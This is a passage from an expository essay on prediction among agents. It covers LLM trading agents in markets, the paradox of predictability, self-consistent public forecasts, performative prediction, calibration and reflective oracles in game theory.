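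Galanis compares these results with experiments on people, most of whom manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. In theory, the agents should have succeeded in all four versions, because a theorem Michael Ostrovsky published in 2012 implies that rational traders would combine their information in any Nash equilibrium, given enough rounds. But giving the agents up to nine rounds did not help, nor did letting them post public comments or telling them how earlier markets had gone.

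The agents might have solved the problem at once by telling one another what they knew in their comments, but they often withheld it. They were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. The agent who trades in round 6 of a nine-round market trades again in round 9, so it still has a reason to withhold its information. The first two agents did not become much more open on their own last turns, when sharing could not have hurt them. The agents do not seem to have planned around when they would trade again.

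More capable agents made more money, but much of their advantage depended on the others being less capable. Galanis scored each model on a published index, on which the January models ranged from 7 to 46. He estimates that an agent would earn about £104 more per market if it alone scored ten points higher, but only about £31 more if all three agents did. These estimates are rough because most teams were three copies of the same model.

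## Can a forecast stay true after it is announced?

A public forecaster reveals her whole forecast, while a trader reveals only part of hers by acting on it. Anyone who hears the public forecast can change their plans, and in the worst case someone does so just to prove it wrong.

Philosophers study this case with a simple counterpredictive device, a box with a red light and a green light. A predictor types in the colour she expects, and a minute later the box switches on the other light. The box needs only a few wires and a switch, and nothing in it is random. In a deterministic world, a predictor who knows enough should be able to work out which light will come on, yet whichever colour she types in is wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

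Scriven's avoider had to work out a secret prediction, which led to the dispute about how much calculation each side could finish. The box only has to read the prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that the predictor can therefore have as much time and computing power as she likes. The predictor still has to hand over her prediction before the box acts.

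### What the box shows about determinism

Rummens and Cuypers reduce the puzzle to two equations. Let *P* be the colour the predictor types in and *A* the colour that comes on. She succeeds if *P* = *A*, but the wiring ensures that *A* = not-*P*. Together these require *P* = not-*P*, which neither colour satisfies.

Learning more about the wiring would not help her. If she types in red whenever she can't find a consistent answer, anyone who knows this, including her, can work out that the green light will come on. She still can't enter green, because entering it would make it wrong. The box therefore prevents her from announcing the outcome correctly, but it doesn't make the outcome uncertain, even to her.

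Rummens and Cuypers argue that a prediction made inside the universe can fail because it is itself a physical event. The laws and the initial state of the universe already determine both what the predictor types and what the box does. Requiring the two to match is a further condition, and nothing guarantees that it holds. An observer outside the universe could always make their prediction match what the box does, because the laws and initial state would not determine that prediction.

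Ismael asks why determinism seemed to promise a perfect predictor, since the laws determine a future event only given the complete state of the world at some earlier time. However many facts a predictor has gathered, Newton's laws allow for one more object whose pull would change the result, so she would also need to know that her list was complete. Relativity makes this harder because information takes time to reach her. If something happens at noon half a light-hour away, nobody here can know about it until half past twelve, but it may affect what happens here at one o'clock.

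This is a good reason to doubt that anyone inside the universe could foresee everything, but it doesn't explain why the predictor fails with the box. Predicting a switch and some wires doesn't require surveying distant space, and a bystander who sees what the predictor has typed can easily predict the light. Ismael's other explanation seems better. Any calculation of the outcome has to include the predictor's own prediction, so she would have to know her answer before working it out.

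In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács summarises Victor Gijsbers's argument that the paradox comes from the halting problem instead. Suppose a box, like Scriven's avoider, calculates the prediction instead of reading it. Anyone who uses the same method as the box will get the wrong answer, even from outside the universe. Takács concludes that nobody can ever predict a deterministic system, but Turing's proof rules out only a single method that works for every program.

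Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts Gijsbers's example but replies that other versions of the paradox contain nothing undecidable. The wired box seems to be one of them, because anyone who knows the predictor's default can quickly calculate the outcome. He also notes that an outside observer could switch to another method, and the box could not respond because it had no way to detect the switch.

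In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst thinks the puzzle shows only that a perfect predictor inside the universe and a working box cannot meet under these rules. He does not consider this a paradox, although he would still like to know why they cannot meet. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the puzzle has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. That seems right if the predictor can keep her forecast secret, but too strong if she has to announce it. The puzzle is also not evidence of free will, since a simple circuit can defy a prediction as well as a person can.

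### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

When an outcome depends on the announced forecast, a correct forecast *P* must satisfy *P* = *f*(*P*), where *f*(*P*) is the outcome that follows from announcing *P*. Rummens and Cuypers think that such equations generally have no solution. This seems too pessimistic even for a box with two lights. Of the four ways such a box could respond to the forecast, two ignore it, one copies it and one reverses it, and only the last leaves the equation without a solution.

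When a forecast is a number, at least one value will stay correct after it is announced, provided the outcome stays within bounds and responds continuously to the announced number. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied a market where suppliers' plans depend on a published price forecast. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied elections where voters react to the polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both studies used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to show that correct public predictions are possible.

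Suppose a forecaster announces a number *x* between 0 and 100, and the outcome *f*(*x*) also falls in that range. If she announces 0, the outcome can't be lower than her forecast, and if she announces 100, it can't be higher. The gap *f*(*x*) − *x* is therefore zero or more at 0 and zero or less at 100. If *f* has no jumps, the gap must be exactly zero for at least one announcement from 0 to 100, and that forecast stays true after it is announced. Brouwer's theorem extends this to many numbers at once, such as the traffic on every road in a county.

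The number of people who respond to a forecast is always a whole number, so their response is never perfectly continuous. This matters little if they change their minds at different forecast values. In a town of 10,000 drivers, each driver who changes her mind moves the total by 0.01 percentage points, so some forecast will be right to within 0.01 points. The error can be much larger if thousands of drivers change their minds at the same forecast value.

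The forecasts and outcomes in these three cases are on a scale of 0 to 100. The first case is attendance at a street festival. More residents attend if they expect a crowd, and the outcome is 30 + 0.4 × forecast. The second is the share of a town's drivers who take the north road to the coast. Fewer drivers take it if they expect traffic, and the outcome is 30 − 1.5 × forecast, but never below 0. The third is also the share who take the north road, but here it is 60 percent if the forecast is below 50. If the forecast is 50 or higher, an app that a fifth of the town uses sends all its users south, and the outcome drops to 40.

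| Announced forecast | Festival | North road | North road with the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 12 | 34.8 | **12** | 60 |
| 40 | 46 | 0 | 60 |
| 50 | **50** | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 54 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 40 |

The festival forecaster should announce 50, because 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50. Her forecasts will also approach 50 if she announces the previous year's attendance each time. If her first forecast is 0, the outcomes are 30, 42, 46.8, 48.7 and so on, and each error is 0.4 times the one before.

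The self-consistent forecast for the north road is 12, since 30 − 1.5 × 12 = 12, but repeated correction does not lead to it. If the forecaster announces 10, the outcome is 15. If she then keeps announcing the latest outcome, the next outcomes are 7.5, 18.75, 1.9, 27.2 and 0, after which they alternate between 30 and 0. Until the outcome reaches zero, each error is 1.5 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. She would do better to correct only part of each error. After announcing 10 and seeing 15, she could have moved her forecast 40 percent of the way to 15, which is 12.

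With the app, no announced forecast is correct, because every forecast below 50 produces 60 and every forecast of 50 or more produces 40. The town now behaves much like the box with two lights. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that the problem can also arise in economic models without such an obvious switch. Unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

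### What the forecaster has to know

A self-consistent forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe her. Suppose only half the drivers listen to the north road forecast, and the rest behave as if it were 0. The outcome is then 30 − 0.75 × forecast, and the self-consistent forecast is about 17. If she assumes that everyone is listening, she will announce 12, and the outcome will be 21.

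Palacio-Vera's model contains two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding traffic. Everyone revises their expectations after being wrong. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even when she couldn't have made a correct private one.

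The second result has more to do with the forecaster's influence than with her foresight. Suppose depositors will all withdraw their money if they expect a run and all leave it in the bank if they don't. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent withdrawals are then both self-consistent, and whichever one a trusted forecaster announces comes true. Ismael describes a simpler case, in which an oracle is asked what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays is correct, so it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers. The forecaster likewise chooses whether there is a run, so her accuracy is no evidence that she understands banks.

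### Retraining a model on data its own use has changed

Forecasters usually act on a model's forecasts, collect data on what happened and retrain the model. Few solve an equation for the self-consistent forecast. In a 2020 paper, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt used the term performative prediction for cases where forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a navigation app's predicted travel times influence which roads drivers choose, and those trips become training data for the next model.

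Perdomo and his colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Their condition for reaching such a model uses three numbers. The first, *ε*, measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The second, *β*, limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes with the data and the parameters. The third, *γ*, is the minimum curvature of the error function as the parameters vary. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is less than 1, retraining always converges to the only stable model.

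For a forecaster who minimises squared error on a single number, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is below 1. In the festival example *ε* is 0.4, and repeated correction converged. On the north road it is 1.5, and the forecasts swung ever more widely. If only half the drivers listen, it falls to 0.75 and the forecasts settle. Retraining is therefore safest for a model that few people use, and a model may become unstable because more people use it. In the app example, no finite *ε* describes the jump at 50.

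A stable model need not be the best one to use. Another model might change people's behaviour in a way that makes them easier to predict, and so make smaller errors once it is in use. Repeated retraining would not find that model, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change behaviour.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, shows that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the data. Although this seems to remove the condition, no correct number exists for the town with the app, so the result can't supply one. It also doesn't show that ordinary retraining converges.

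The explanation is that the proof counts forecasts as accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts. This standard is called outcome indistinguishability, and how strict it is depends on the tests. Suppose the forecaster in the town with the app announces 49 and 51 on alternate Saturdays, and the outcomes are 60 and 40 respectively. She is wrong by 11 points every week, but she passes a test that compares averages because the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.

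### How randomising helps

The forecaster could do better by sending each app user a separate message. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each user receives a forecast of 49 or 51, and the app responds only to the message on that user's phone. About half the users then go south, so the outcome is about 50, and every message is within about one point of the truth. Randomising removes the jump, because if a fraction *q* of users receive the higher number, the outcome is 60 − 20*q*, which changes continuously with *q*. Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that Wyeth and colleagues used for the grain of truth problem, also randomise where a definite answer would make itself false.

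Randomising also helps a forecaster who gives probabilities to an adversary. In 1985, the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every possible sequence of events. In Dawid's version, which works like Putnam's diagonal argument, an adversary who can work out each day's forecast makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise. Each probability the forecaster gives is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. For example, it rains on every day with a forecast of 40 percent and on no day with a forecast of 70 percent.

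Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises her forecasts can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes. An adversary who knows her method and all her past forecasts may even choose the outcomes, but must choose each day's outcome before seeing the forecast she draws that day.

Foster's later, simpler proof shows how this works. Suppose she uses only the forecasts 0, 10, 20, up to 100 percent, and keeps a separate record for each. On the days she forecast 50 percent, it might have rained six more times than expected, and on the days she forecast 60 percent, three fewer. A forecast of 0 can never have been too high, nor a forecast of 100 too low. So the list must contain either a forecast with no net error or two neighbouring forecasts, the lower of which has been too low and the higher too high. This is the same reasoning used to show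 that there is a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 100.

If she finds a forecast with no error, she uses it. Otherwise she chooses randomly between the two neighbouring forecasts, giving each a probability proportional to the other's error. Here she announces 50 percent with probability 3/9 and 60 percent with probability 6/9. Rain worsens the record for 50 if she drew 50, but improves the record for 60 if she drew 60. Dry weather does the reverse. With these probabilities the two effects almost cancel on average, whatever the weather, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing rain over dry weather or the reverse. She can make the remaining effect as small as she likes by spacing the forecasts on her list more closely.

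The draw works only if it stays secret. The box with two lights reads the colour the predictor types in, so choosing it by coin toss would not help her. The messages to app users worked instead because no single driver could respond to all of them. A forecaster who reads one number out on the radio has neither advantage.

In a game where the players move simultaneously, the random draw stays secret until it no longer matters. Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 that if every player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' play and chooses a best response, the long-run frequencies of play approach correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which nobody who knows the pattern and their own part in it would want to act differently. In matching pennies, the only such pattern is for each of the four combinations of coins to come up a quarter of the time. This doesn't contradict Foster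 and Young's impossibility theorem, because calibration only requires forecasts to be right on average.

### Why calibration may tell the user little

Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. One forecaster announces 30 percent every morning. Another announces 90 percent on a quarter of days and 10 percent on the rest, and it rains on 90 percent and 10 percent of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A common measure of forecast quality, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry weather), is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second.

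A calibrated forecaster can also miss an obvious pattern. If rainy and dry days strictly alternate, a constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated, even though each day's weather can be predicted from the day before. One remedy is to require calibration on odd and even days separately, or on the days after rain. Randomised methods like Foster and Vohra's can meet any finite list of such requirements, but someone must first choose requirements that detect the pattern.

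Their theorem also makes calibration weak evidence of expertise. The forecaster with the list of records knows nothing about clouds or air pressure, but by adjusting her forecasts to her past errors, she will eventually be calibrated whatever the weather does. To judge whether a forecaster understands the weather, a user needs to check how much her forecasts vary with it.

When forecasts influence events, even a perfect record of confident predictions may be misleading. Suppose an analyst predicts each month that a particular bank will fail, and her readers then withdraw enough money to make it fail. She will be right every time, but her record would look the same if she had found banks that were about to fail anyway. To distinguish the two cases, she could write down each forecast, toss a coin to decide whether to publish it, and compare how often the banks fail with and without publication.

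## Reflective oracles: agents with consistent models of one another

The programs of Holmes and Moriarty never finished, because each had to run the other. One way to study what they could do without this obstacle is to give both programs an oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a hypothetical device that a program can query while it runs, and that correctly answers even questions no program could answer.

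An oracle that solves the halting problem would let Moriarty's program predict any ordinary program. But Holmes's program can use the oracle too, and a halting oracle only covers programs that don't use it. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use the first one, but if both men get the stronger oracle, the same problem recurs. At every level, agents can predict only those with a weaker oracle than their own.

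In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. They wanted a foundation for game theory that treats players as an ordinary part of the world. Game theorists normally start from a list of the players, but an agent that models the world as physicists do has to predict other agents the same way it predicts rocks.

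### Questions the oracle may answer at random

A reflective oracle takes a program and a number *p* between 0 and 1, and answers yes or no to whether the program outputs 1 with probability above *p*. The program may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. Suppose for now that the program always stops and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. It draws afresh each time, so a program that asks the same question twice may get different answers.

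Suppose a program called Liar queries the oracle about whether Liar outputs 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that Liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes, so *q* would be 1 and Liar would never output 1, a contradiction. If 1 − *q* were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and Liar would always output 1, also a contradiction. So 1 − *q* must be exactly one half, in which case the oracle may answer at random, and it answers yes half the time.

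Other programs need other odds.

| What the program does | Probability that it outputs 1 | Consistent values of *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Asks if its probability is above 0.5, does the opposite | 1 − *q* | 0.5 |
| Asks if its probability is above 0.7, does the opposite | 1 − *q* | 0.3 |
| Asks twice if its probability is above 0.5, outputs 0 only after two yeses | 1 − *q*² | About 0.71 |
| Asks if its probability is above 0.5, outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no | *q* | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

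The program in the third row queries the oracle twice, so it can sometimes get two different answers. This doesn't help it, because the oracle's probabilities already account for the second query. The program in the last row returns whatever the oracle answers, so three different answers from the oracle would be consistent.

Liar is a counterpredictive device, like the box with two lights. The oracle gets the odds of Liar's output right but does not predict which digit it will be. The predictor failed against the box because she had to type in a definite colour, whereas a reflective oracle never has to give a definite answer where one would be wrong.

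### Why a consistent set of answers exists

The odds have to work for every program at once, because programs can query the oracle about one another. There are infinitely many programs, but Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such a set of odds exists.

An infinite table can assign a number between 0 and 1 to every question, as the probability that the oracle answers yes, and to every program, as the probability that it outputs 1. The table describes a reflective oracle if the following correction can leave it unchanged. A program's new entry depends on its first step. If it tosses a coin, for example, it continues as one of two other programs, and its new entry is the average of their entries, weighted by the coin's odds. If it consults the oracle, the weights come from the entry for that question. A question's new entry is 1 if the entry for the program in the question is above *p*, 0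 if it is below *p*, and any number from 0 to 1 if it equals *p*.

Brouwer's theorem, which guaranteed a self-consistent traffic forecast, does not apply here because the correct answer jumps from no to yes at *p*. A related theorem by Shizuo Kakutani allows such a jump if every value in between is permitted at the point where it happens. The oracle meets this condition because it can randomise between no and yes in any proportion when the probability is exactly *p*. Randomised messages filled in the jump in the same way for the forecaster in the town with the app.

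### How an agent uses the oracle

An agent needs only one question to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 earns it $20 and action 1 earns it $15, and that it values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1)/2,

which is 0.375 here, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. If the world contains other agents, the small program has to run them to find out what each action earns. But each of them stops after putting one question of its own to the oracle, so the endless chain of simulations never starts.

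In matching pennies, let *p* and *q* now be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The formula gives *q* for the first player, so she asks whether the second player is more likely than not to show heads. It gives 1 − *p* for the second player, so he asks whether she is more likely than not to show tails. If *q* were above one half, the oracle's answer would lead her to show heads every time. Its answer to him would then lead him to show tails every time, so *q* would be zero, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction rules out values of *q* below one half, so *q* is one half, and so is *p*.

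Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions consistently, and every Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. A player of matching pennies still has no reason to prefer choosing heads exactly half the time over any other strategy, but she leaves ties to the oracle, which breaks them with the probabilities that keep every player's forecasts correct.

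### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

These agents know one another's programs. In the grain of truth problem, agents instead have to learn one another's strategies, and the best plan must be among the strategies they consider possible. A small set of strategies that meets this condition can easily stop meeting it when another strategy is added. For example, adding tit for tat to Kalai and Lehrer's set for the repeated prisoner's dilemma means that the set no longer contains the best plan. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting.

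In their solution, the agent considers every environment that a program with access to one particular reflective oracle could generate. It initially gives each program a positive probability, for example one that halves with each extra bit in the program's shortest description. The agent's forecast is the average of the programs' forecasts, weighted by each program's current probability.

For this to solve the problem, a program with the oracle must be able to make the same forecast. It can compute any other program's probabilities by asking the oracle whether each is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters, and so on, halving the range each time. The program must also be able to carry out the best plan given the forecast. An ordinary program could calculate the values of two actions more and more precisely, but if the values were equal, it could never confirm this. The agent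 instead asks the oracle which action is better, and in a tie either answer will do.

Other agents that reason this way are therefore programs on the agent's own list, even though they are as powerful as it is. Each agent gives the others a positive probability from the start, and this positive probability is the grain of truth.

The list also contains programs that run forever without any output, and no program can filter them all out. The oracle treats each of them as if it did output something, with probabilities that the oracle assigns. This treatment matters for the impossibility theorems.

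### Known games and unknown games

Kalai and Lehrer's original problem concerned players who know their own payoffs and repeat the same game forever. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three people behind the 2016 work, say that it did not fully state or prove a solution, and they supply one. If the game's payoffs are computable and every player is a Bayesian who starts with a belief of the kind just described, play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players need not know that the others are Bayesians. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds both end up choosing heads about half the time. A Bayesian never needs to randomise to maximise its expected payoff, so the randomness again comes from the way the oracle breaks ties.

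Their more general results drop the assumption that the players know the game. The results apply to any game that a program could run with finitely many players and actions, whether or not the game repeats and whether it is cooperative, competitive or a mixture. Players may see only part of what happens, and at first they may not know that anyone else is playing.

Bayesian players in this setting can fail to reach an equilibrium even when their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives the truth a positive probability. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesians play matching pennies without knowing it. The first shows heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third. The second player could win every round by doing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But he starts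 out believing that any departure from his routine would very likely mean never winning again. Winning one round in three seems better than that, so he never tries anything else and never finds out that he is wrong. The first player has a similar belief about her own routine, so she keeps to it too.

Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, avoids this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, rather than averaging over all of them. It follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. If the second player assigns the true hypothesis a probability of 1 percent, he will act on it in about one draw in a hundred and discover that nothing terrible happens.

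Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players are Thompson samplers using the same oracle, then in any computable game, for any *ε* > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within *ε* of a best response approaches 1. This result is very general, but it is weak where mistakes are permanent, because it compares each player with the best that player could still do from its present position. A Thompson sampler acting on a mistaken hypothesis may take an action that leads to ruin. Afterwards it counts as playing optimally, because nothing it does makes any difference.

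### Agents that predict themselves

Planning many moves ahead takes a lot of computation, so developers of game-playing programs often train a program to predict which move its own planning would select. In 2023, Catt and colleagues applied this idea to an idealised agent called Self-AIXI. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly. Self-AIXI plans only its current action. It predicts its later actions from its past behaviour, and chooses the current action that looks best if it then behaves as predicted.

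These forecasts can become accurate only if Self-AIXI's own strategy is among those it considers, and Catt and colleagues had not constructed a set of strategies with this property. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies available to programs with a reflective oracle form such a set, which lets the agent have consistent beliefs about itself. This result does not prove that the agent will eventually act as well as one that plans everything, because the available proof needs a further condition that nobody had established for any set of strategies and environments.

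Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, and updates its self-beliefs when it acts and its world-beliefs when it observes something. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions and observations as one sequence. The agent updates its beliefs about the universe after each action as well as each observation, so its own actions can be evidence about what others will do.

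Suppose an agent is about to play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier, and gives equal probability to two hypotheses about its opponent. Either the opponent runs the same program and will make the same choice, or the opponent is a stranger who cooperates half the time. Under both hypotheses, the agent considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| If the agent | Probability that the opponent cooperates | Expected points |
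|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 |
| Defects | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 |

It therefore cooperates. An agent that did not treat its own action as evidence would put the probability of cooperation at 0.5 in both rows. It would expect 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the first agent is right to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists hold that one should choose the action that would be the best news about the world, and Meulemans and colleagues side with them. Causal decision theorists reply that the agent's choice does not affect its opponent's, and that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The prediction itself is less controversial, because if the opponent may well be a copy of the agent, a bystander who saw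 the agent cooperate would also think the opponent more likely to cooperate.

If the agent initially gives the actual universe a positive probability, its forecasts of its own actions and observations converge to the true probabilities. The total error is at most proportional to the logarithm of one over that initial probability. For example, if describing the universe takes 1,000 bits and the agent initially gives it a probability of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, the limit is proportional to 1,000 rather than 2<sup>1000</sup>.

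The actual universe contains the agent, so the grain of truth problem returns in a new form. Meulemans and colleagues solve it both with reflective oracles and with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, a single forecaster that averages over all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult it. An agent asks it whether the next digit in a sequence has a probability above *p*. The inductor leaves out programs that stop producing output, whereas a reflective oracle invents an output for them. All agents that use the inductor must start with the same beliefs, and each can query it only a limited number of times per action. This limit rules out perfect planning over an unlimited future, but an agent can plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on its forecast of itself after that.

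The paper presents these agents as an idealised model of AI agents built on large pretrained networks. Both kinds of agent predict actions and observations in one sequence. The oracle's predictions about agents that use it are consistent with what those agents do by definition, but a pretrained network's predictions about agents that use the same network need not be.

### The price of consistency

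No program can calculate, even roughly, the odds that a reflective oracle answers yes. If one could, a modified Liar could calculate the odds for the question about itself instead of asking the oracle. It would then output 0 if a yes was more likely than not and 1 otherwise. The oracle would have to give the correct definite answer about that digit, but the modified Liar would have chosen the digit to make that answer wrong.

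Leike and colleagues show that a program can nevertheless approach the odds of some reflective oracle in the limit. The program numbers all the questions. At stage *k* it assigns odds to the first *k* of them, rounded to a multiple of 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, and runs the programs they mention for *k* steps to check whether anything contradicts those odds. If something does, it tries other odds, and if none work, it revises the odds it assigned at earlier stages. For Liar, the program eventually refutes any odds that stay away from one half. Each stage has only finitely many possible assignments, so the program revises it only finitely often, and its odds for any question converge.

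A function that can be approached in this way is called limit-computable. Limit-computability gives no bound on how long the program takes, and the program cannot detect whether it has made its last revision. If someone stops it after a billion steps, the odds it has produced may be nearly right or completely wrong, with no general way to tell which.

The agents also have to share an oracle. Suppose each of the two friends who want to meet asks whether the other is more likely than not to go to the first café. One reflective oracle sends both to the first café, and another sends both to the second. A third makes both choose at random, so they meet only half the time. All three oracles are consistent. But if one friend consulted the first oracle and the other consulted the second, they would go to different cafés, even though each had a consistent model of their meeting.

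Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for other groups that already cooperate to some extent. It is much less plausible for the bank and the fraudster. Sharing an oracle makes no difference in a single round of matching pennies with known programs, since every reflective oracle gives the same odds. But the proofs that agents learn to predict each other all assume that the agents consult the same oracle.

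Even with a shared oracle, an agent may learn very little about what another agent will do. The bank's agent might ask which of two groups of accounts the fraudster's agent will attack tonight, and the consistent answer might be a probability of one half for each group. That forecast is correct, but the bank could have made it without an oracle. Consistency guarantees that agents are right about one another's probabilities, but those probabilities may be far from 0 or 1.

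### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

Wyeth and colleagues explain that these agents do not contradict Nachbar's theorem or Foster and Young's theorem, because each theorem depends on an assumption that the oracle violates.

Nachbar's argument relies on deterministic strategies. In the version discussed here, whenever the players consider a random strategy possible, they must also consider possible some deterministic strategy that takes only actions the random one takes with at least some minimum probability. The set of strategies built from the oracle does not meet this requirement. It includes a strategy that in round *t* asks the oracle about the *t*-th program on a list and then does the opposite. If that program is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round *t*. The list includes every deterministic program in the set, so each of them must, in some round,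 take an action that this strategy would never take then.

Foster and Young's conclusion holds for almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range, but not necessarily for all. The oracle's agents can only have payoffs that a program can compute. These are so few among the real numbers that a draw from a continuous range has zero probability of producing one, so the two theorems concern different games.

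That answer is correct but not very satisfying, since every payoff stored in a real computer is computable. The more interesting difference is in the forecasts. In the ice-cream game, B could be exactly indifferent between heads and tails only by coincidence. The oracle removes the need for coincidence because it determines part of each agent's forecast, namely the contributions from programs that never output anything. It can set these contributions so that heads and tails are exactly equal in value. In effect, the values it sets depend on both players' tastes, although neither player knows the other's.

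These results show that rational agents can have accurate beliefs about one another if something has made their beliefs compatible in advance, a possibility that Nachbar had left open. They do not show that two strangers can become predictable to each other just by watching each other play.

### What a bounded agent could approximate

Real agents need answers to only finitely many questions. Fallenstein and colleagues show that ordinary computation can find consistent answers to a finite list of questions, provided that the programs on the list consult the oracle only about one another and only a bounded number of times. Their method turns the list into a game in which each question is a player who chooses yes or no, and additional players ensure that repeated questions get the same odds. With *n* questions and at most *B* consultations per program, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players, so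 ten questions and three consultations require 70. Any method of finding a Nash equilibrium of this game also finds consistent answers.

This is much more practical than approaching an oracle in the limit, but the agent still needs the other agents' programs, and nobody knows a fast method for finding equilibria in all large games.

A cruder approach is to correct a guess repeatedly and average the results. If an agent first guesses that the oracle answers no to Liar's question, Liar outputs 1, so the agent corrects its guess to yes. Liar then outputs 0, so the agent corrects its guess back to no. The guesses alternate forever, but the share of yeses approaches one half. Oesterheld's simulating programs also came close to the oracle's answer when they played matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues note that limited computing power forces any real chain of mutual reasoning to end, and that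 a reflective oracle is one idealised picture of how it ends.

Approximate answers rarely produce exact ties, so bounded agents can keep randomising only if they tolerate small losses, as the players do in Foster and Young's 2003 model. Those players need no oracle and no shared beliefs. Their model is a better guide than the reflective oracle for two agents that only have to learn from each other's behaviour in a repeated game. But the oracle also covers games that never repeat and whose rules the players do not know.

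In matching pennies, the oracle's answer is easy to approximate but almost useless. It is more useful to the two friends, since a definite forecast would let them meet every day, but several answers are consistent. If both work out the answer by repeated correction, starting from the guess that the other will probably go to the first café, both will go there. If they start from different guesses, they may each arrive at a consistent answer and sit alone in different cafés. The friends therefore have to agree beforehand on the procedure and the starting guess, which together replace the shared oracle.

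## Can the population be forecast when its members cannot?

If each of 10,000 drivers independently takes the north road with probability 0.3, nobody can say what a particular driver will do, but the total will fall between 2,900 and 3,100 about 97 percent of the time. Totals can also be regular when people respond to one another, but then the forecaster has to know how they respond. In matching pennies, for example, the share of heads may settle at one half even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

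This is hard to find out with people, because an economist can't put the same driver in the same traffic 200 times with no memory of the earlier trips. She can do almost exactly that with an agent built on a language model. She describes a situation in a prompt, records the answer, starts afresh, and changes one detail at a time. Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that an agent given the same prompt also behaves the same way in a test as in a population, whereas people may behave differently in a laboratory.

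### From one agent to a thousand

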